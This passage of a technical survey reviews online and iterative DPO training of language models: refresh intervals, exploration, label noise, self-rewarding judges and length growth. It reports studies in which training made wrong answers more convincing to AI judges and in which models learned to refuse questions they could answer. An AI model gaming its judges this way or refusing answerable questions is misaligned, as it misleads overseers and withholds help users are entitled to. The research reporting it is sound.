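| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. The differences among the semi-online runs, online DPO and GRPO are within the margin of error, while offline DPO scores 3.5 to 5 points lower. This fits an observation by Tang and colleagues that shuffling an online run's data did harm only when the shuffling was heavy. Training apparently still works with somewhat outdated answers, as long as they resemble what the model currently writes.

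Chat training was more sensitive to the refresh interval. An interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use, and the model would have gone through all 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the semi-online and online results as similar, but on Arena-Hard, semi-online DPO with an interval of 10 updates scored 7 points below online DPO. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the two were within a point. The safe interval for chat is therefore uncertain, and it may depend on the judge as well as on how quickly the model changes.

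Refreshing added 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 in this study and 4 in the study by Kim, Yun and colleagues. The benchmark and model size were almost the same, but the training differed a lot. Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate about three times as high and a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.05, both of which let a model move further from its starting point. The further it moves, the less its early answers resemble its current ones, so fixed pairs should become outdated sooner. They also refreshed the pairs far more often and used a different reward model. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

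### Searching for answers the model rarely writes

Online DPO can learn only from answers that it happens to sample. If the best answer has a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand pairs have about a 2% chance of including it. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can be extremely slow. For any beta below about 0.087, they construct a problem with just two possible answers and a reference model that rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO then stays well short of the best possible result for at least the first

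$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

pairs. At a beta of 0.05 that is only six pairs, but at 0.01 it is about 134,000. This is a worst case, and the bound is harmless at moderate values of beta. It becomes a serious obstacle when developers use a small beta because they want the model to find answers far from those it started with.

Kim, Yun and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict this result, because it holds only if the first batch is large enough to make up for the starting model's poor coverage. When the best answers are very rare, that batch may have to be impossibly large.

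Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) makes the model try unfamiliar answers deliberately. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the reference model writes the other. After a labeller has compared them, the method trains on all the pairs collected so far with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$$

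where $\tilde y$ is the reference model's answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Minimising the second sum makes typical reference answers less likely, so probability moves to answers that the reference seldom writes. If those answers are bad, they lose their comparisons in later rounds and the DPO term pushes them back down.

The relation between scores and probabilities from which DPO derives its loss explains why this term is a sensible way to explore. Rearranged, it reads

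$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)} = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the RLHF objective that any model could reach under the reward $r$. Making the left-hand side small on reference answers therefore favours rewards under which the best possible model would score far above the reference. Many rewards fit a limited set of labels about equally well, and XPO picks one for which this gap is among the largest. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this principle optimism. The model generates new answers based on this optimistic estimate, and the labels on those answers either confirm or correct it.

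XPO is thus designed to encourage the drift towards unseen answers that makes offline DPO unreliable. The drift is useful in XPO because the model then samples those answers and a labeller judges them. Adding XPO's extra term to training on fixed pairs would move probability to unfamiliar answers without any new labels to correct the mistakes.

XPO has a strong theoretical guarantee that it finds a near-optimal model with a manageable number of pairs, even if the starting model has poor coverage, provided the problem meets certain conditions that make exploration possible. There is much less evidence from language models. In an experiment they describe as a proof of concept, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or simpler exploration while using significantly less preference data. They also note that two other groups, working independently at the same time,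 added similar terms to DPO and found benefits.

A cruder approach is to reward the model for varying its choice of next token. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this because online and semi-online training on mathematics made the model's token choices much more predictable, which leaves fewer new answers to discover. They tested several reward strengths but could not keep variety stable throughout training.

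Kim, Yun and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance so that comparisons give as much information as possible about every direction in which answers can differ. In theory, two rounds are enough, whatever the starting model's coverage. But designing the distribution means solving an optimisation problem over the possible answers to every prompt, which is impractical for free-form text. Their language-model experiments don't include this step.

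## Limits of online and iterative training

Each new pair of answers collected during training needs a preference label. The labeller learned its standard from one set of answers and has to apply it to another, which changes as the model does. Repeated training therefore moves the generalisation problem from the model to the labeller, and a mistake the labeller makes consistently can enter the training data in every round.

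### Errors in the labels

Lin and colleagues tested how much the labeller matters. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and an explicit reward model on the same pairs. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the new answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent.

| Labeller | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
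|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 with the implicit one, which ranks unfamiliar wordings less accurately. Almost all of the gain came in the first round. The experiment used only one small model. A score near 12% on 805 prompts also has a sampling error of about one point, so the implicit reward may have added nothing.

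Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a more controlled version in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled HH-RLHF using a large reward model in place of human judgement, so they knew the true preference for every pair, and trained Pythia models on the result. They then used each type of reward to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers, and the explicit reward was more accurate every time. The test probably favours it somewhat, because the model that replaced human judgement was also an explicit reward model.

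They then flipped some of the original labels. The table shows win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen answers. DP3O, their own method, trains only on the fixed pairs.

| Training | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
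| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |

Iterative DPO ended ahead of offline DPO with clean labels and with 30% of labels flipped. With 45% flipped, it got worse every round and finished far below the model it started from, while offline DPO caused no such decline. Random mistakes can't easily explain this, since a labeller that is right slightly more than half the time should still move the model slowly in the right direction. More likely, the preference model learned an accidental pattern from the nearly random labels and applied it to every new pair. In offline DPO, the flipped labels partly cancel one another out.

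Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of many samples makes labelling errors matter more. If a labeller's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average half of the score gap between the two selected answers is error. Drawing more samples widens the gap but does not change this proportion.

DP3O uses the explicit reward model without generating any answers. The reward model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen answer in each fixed pair is better, and the DPO loss uses $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$ as its target probability instead of 1. This gives the learned margin a finite target, much like the weighted loss used for Ministral 3. With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO, so better use of the original labels could provide half the benefit of iterating. Zhang and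 colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous given the remaining 4.7 points. However, DP3O took only 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

Errors can also persist through the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels distort the model in one round and that model becomes the reference for the next, the distortion enters the next round's objective. A fixed labeller can also become less reliable as the model being trained changes. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model labelled answers for a 3-billion-parameter model, and its judgements fitted the larger model's new answers less and less well as training went on.

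The judge that labels the training data may score a model highly even when training has damaged it. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues ran online DPO with judges of very different strength. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small and old language model, trained models often beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time as scored by DeBERTa, but some lost more than 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. A stronger reward model gave win rates of only 50% to 60% but did less damage.

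### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also labels the preference data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after the supervised stage, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two.

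The model also became a better judge, as measured by agreement with human rankings. This is the method's main attraction, because a fixed reward model can't improve during training. But the model did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly learned to make better use of its existing knowledge. If a model has learned something false, it may both write the error and reward it, and later rounds won't necessarily expose it.

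In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model answered each problem and judged its own answers without seeing the solution, then was trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also checked the answers against the real solutions but did not use the results in training. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

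Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. The original judge accepted 65% of them before training and 91% after. Judges from other model families also accepted more, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of one judge. Even when a panel of judges from three families had to agree unanimously, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

The share of accepted answers can exceed the share of correct ones only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so the gap between the two shares can't be larger than the model's error rate. Zhou deliberately kept that rate high by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model could reason and got most problems right, the gap was much smaller. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model does badly, including many in the unfamiliar domains where developers would most like it to improve without human labels.

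A judge can also doubt correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, found that when an AI judge doubted a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse questions it could have answered. A jury of judges didn't remove the problem.

### Pairs that become more alike

Iterative training can weaken its own signal even when the judge is good. As the model improves, its worst samples improve too, so the answers in each pair differ less in quality. Training also concentrates probability on fewer answers, so two samples are more likely to match. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, two samples match half the time, but if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, they match 82% of the time.

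Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of self-rewarding. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the answers' internal representations became more similar. Narrower gaps also make the labels less reliable. Part of the measured narrowing may come from the scoring scale, which stops at 5 and so leaves little room between two good answers.

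They also prove a bound on the part of the DPO gradient that sets its direction:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the update should vanish and training should collapse. The theorem guarantees this only if $C$ stays bounded, and the experiment doesn't show a collapse. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in each of the four rounds, from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%, although the gains slowed. Training on similar pairs can also do harm through likelihood displacement, which couldn't happen if the gradient vanished.

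The remedy is to take the rejected answer from the original model whenever its worst sample scores below the current model's worst. This change alone raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. The full method also trains a temporary next version of the model and uses its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher. With both changes, the win rate reached 27.9% in two rounds, which used about as much compute as four ordinary rounds.

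The improvement over ordinary self-rewarding was 12.5 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but 3.1 for Llama 70B and almost nothing for Llama 3B. The training transferred somewhat to tasks outside its data, with Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rising from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% under ordinary self-rewarding.

Another possible remedy is to sample many answers and select pairs that differ widely in quality. Oh and colleagues tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Its win rates were no better than those from random pairs, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle took 20 times as long. It did seem to protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B, from losing benchmark accuracy. With the DeBERTa judge, that model's accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on random pairs, varying enormously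 between runs, but hardly changed on selected pairs. Because a wide gap in implicit reward doesn't guarantee a wide gap in quality, the test is weak evidence about selecting pairs with a good explicit reward model.

### Fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones

Pan and colleagues argue that a shrinking gap between the two answers in a pair need not matter much. They show (Theorem 4.5) that online DPO is almost the same as supervised training on the chosen answers when those answers come from a fixed, good source and the rejected answers are fresh samples from the current model.

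The argument starts from the gradient weight. If beta is small, the learned margin is close to zero and the weight is about one half for every pair. The rejected answers' term in the DPO gradient then averages to zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

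Suppose the model writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and each has its own adjustable score. Rejecting A lowers its score by 0.2 units and raises B's by 0.2. Rejecting B has the reverse effect, with a size of 0.8. The first happens four times as often, so the two cancel. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

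which is the gradient of supervised training plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

The approximation holds only when the learned margin is small, which a small beta doesn't guarantee. If the log-ratios are +10 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one, the margin at a beta of 0.1 is 2 and the gradient weight is 0.12, not 0.5. Lowering beta shrinks the margin for given log-ratios, but it also lets the model move further from the reference, which makes the log-ratios larger. The theorem is therefore most accurate early in training, while the model is still close to the reference.

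In tests with the Tülu 3 checkpoint, online DPO and supervised training on the same chosen answers gave very similar results. On UltraFeedback, online DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised training. On Open Assistant 2, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Across both datasets and all five benchmarks, online DPO was ahead in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point, so the rejected answers, which only DPO uses, may have contributed a little.

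Their offline runs give less support to the claim that the contrast between answers is unimportant. Offline DPO with the same UltraFeedback chosen answers and fixed, very poor rejected ones scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. On the other four benchmarks, it beat the online version by 0.7 to 4.2 points. The model apparently learned something from the poor rejected answers that it did not learn from fresh samples or supervised training.

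SPIN, which also keeps the chosen answers fixed and samples the rejected ones from the current model, gives similar evidence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, four rounds of SPIN raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 only from 8.7% to 8.9%. A small gain is what we would expect if SPIN amounts to further supervised training, because the model had already been trained that way on answers from the same datasets.

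The theorem doesn't apply to self-rewarding training or most iterative DPO, because the current model writes both answers and a labeller chooses between them. If the labeller chose at random, the chosen answers' term would also average to zero. All of the useful signal therefore comes from the labeller's choices, which is why narrow pairs and unreliable labels are so damaging together.

### When a model's own answers help

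Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for up to two rounds on either existing UltraFeedback answers or answers sampled from the model itself. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
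| Existing answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama did better with its own answers from the start, and two rounds of training on them gave the highest score of all, 44.5%. Zephyr, which had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from existing answers in the first round and from its own in the second. Phi-2 did slightly worse with its own answers, but the differences are close to sampling error at such low scores.

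Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. Diverse answers help in the first, and high-quality answers close to what the model would write help in the second. This explanation is partly circular if the results determine which stage a model is in, so they also propose a separate test that estimates the stage from the two sources of answers. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a weak model's samples contain few good answers for the labeller to choose and existing data can supply them. This is compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help most when good answers are rare, because their model could reach its goal of shorter answers in small steps.

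Pan and colleagues' mixing experiment also suggests that the quality of the chosen answers matters. They sampled rejected answers from the model and mixed them into a fixed dataset. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were strong, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were weak. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further benefit. The mixture with strong chosen answers also scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K but 1.9 points lower on TruthfulQA. These rejected answers came from a selection procedure, so their effects need not cancel, unlike those of the unfiltered samples in the theorem.

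Pairing the two sources directly may work better than using either alone. *AIR* (2025) started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint and gave every dataset the same distribution of quality gaps. Training on mixed pairs, with one on-policy answer and one from another model, beat training on pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and on purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. With mixed pairs, a model could in principle learn to recognise the author of each answer, as may have happened with the safety data described earlier, but that risk should be smaller when the preferred answer can come from either source.

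It is less clear which tasks benefit. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended requests. But Llama's results in the table come from open-ended requests, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger gain from refreshing pairs in chat than in mathematics. The starting model and the labeller may matter more than the type of task.

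### Answers that grow longer

Many judges prefer long answers, and iterative training can compound that preference. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,324 characters to 1,567 after the first round and 1,882 after the fourth. Their own method reached 2,063 after two rounds. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr's answers grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after one round of training on existing answers, and to 2,575 after a second round on its own answers. Length-controlled win rates adjust statistically for length, but users still have to read the longer answers.

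Training can make answers shorter as well as longer. Llama's answers shortened from 1,924 characters to 1,605 after a round on existing UltraFeedback answers, and lengthened with each round on its own answers. Whether answers grow or shrink depends on which of the available answers the labeller prefers. Answers also shrank in Lanchantin and colleagues' unstable mathematics runs, where short solutions were more often correct.

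*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controls length when it builds the preference pairs. It treats answers with scores close to the highest as equally good and chooses the shortest of them, then rejects the longest answer with a score near the bottom. For example, if the scores run from 1 to 5 and the tolerance is a quarter of that range, it chooses the shortest answer that scores at least 4 and rejects the longest that scores at most 2. Over four rounds of self-rewarding training with this rule, average answer length stayed between 1,940 and 2,005 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%.

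A similar correction may explain why implicit rewards sometimes work as labellers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* discourages the implicit reward from favouring long answers and mixes in human preference pairs from the first round of DPO. It reports gains of 8.0 and 9.4 points in length-controlled win rate for two base models, far more than the one point Lin and colleagues found. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

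### Better judges, checkable answers and new prompts

Using a separate judge instead of the model's own judgements helps if the judge is good enough. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of AutoJ, a model built for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging, while the 13-billion-parameter version clearly improved both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method.

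Developers can also train the judge alongside the model. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model compares pairs of its own judgements and learns from the better one by DPO. After four rounds, its length-controlled win rate was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without judge training. The gap varied between rounds and was only 0.6 points after the third. Because the loop uses no outside information, it can make the judge more consistent without correcting an error that the model makes when answering, judging and comparing judgements.

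For problems with a definite answer, changing how the judge works may be more effective than using a larger one. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Training on the verdicts from the second method also stopped the model from learning to write convincing errors. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a task with a single answer, which an essay doesn't have.

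Exact checks remove the need for a judge. In Zhou's control experiment, the same DPO procedure with labels from the correct solutions raised accuracy by only about 3 points, but it did not make wrong answers more convincing. These results suggest that accurate labels prevent this failure but do not make the model learn quickly. A program that checks only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead has the model judge each step of a solution. This gives more detailed feedback but brings back the problem of shared errors.

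New prompts plausibly help, but this claim has the least direct evidence. Yuan and colleagues generated new prompts for every round, and Lin and colleagues switched to a new set after the first stage of DPO. In both experiments the answers and labels changed at the same time, so the effect of the prompts can't be separated from the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared chat, mathematics and mixed prompts, and found that mathematics scores rose or fell depending on which prompts they used. A useful test would compare repeated prompts with new ones from the same domain and from a different one, keeping the labeller and the number of pairs fixed. It would measure performance in both domains after each round.
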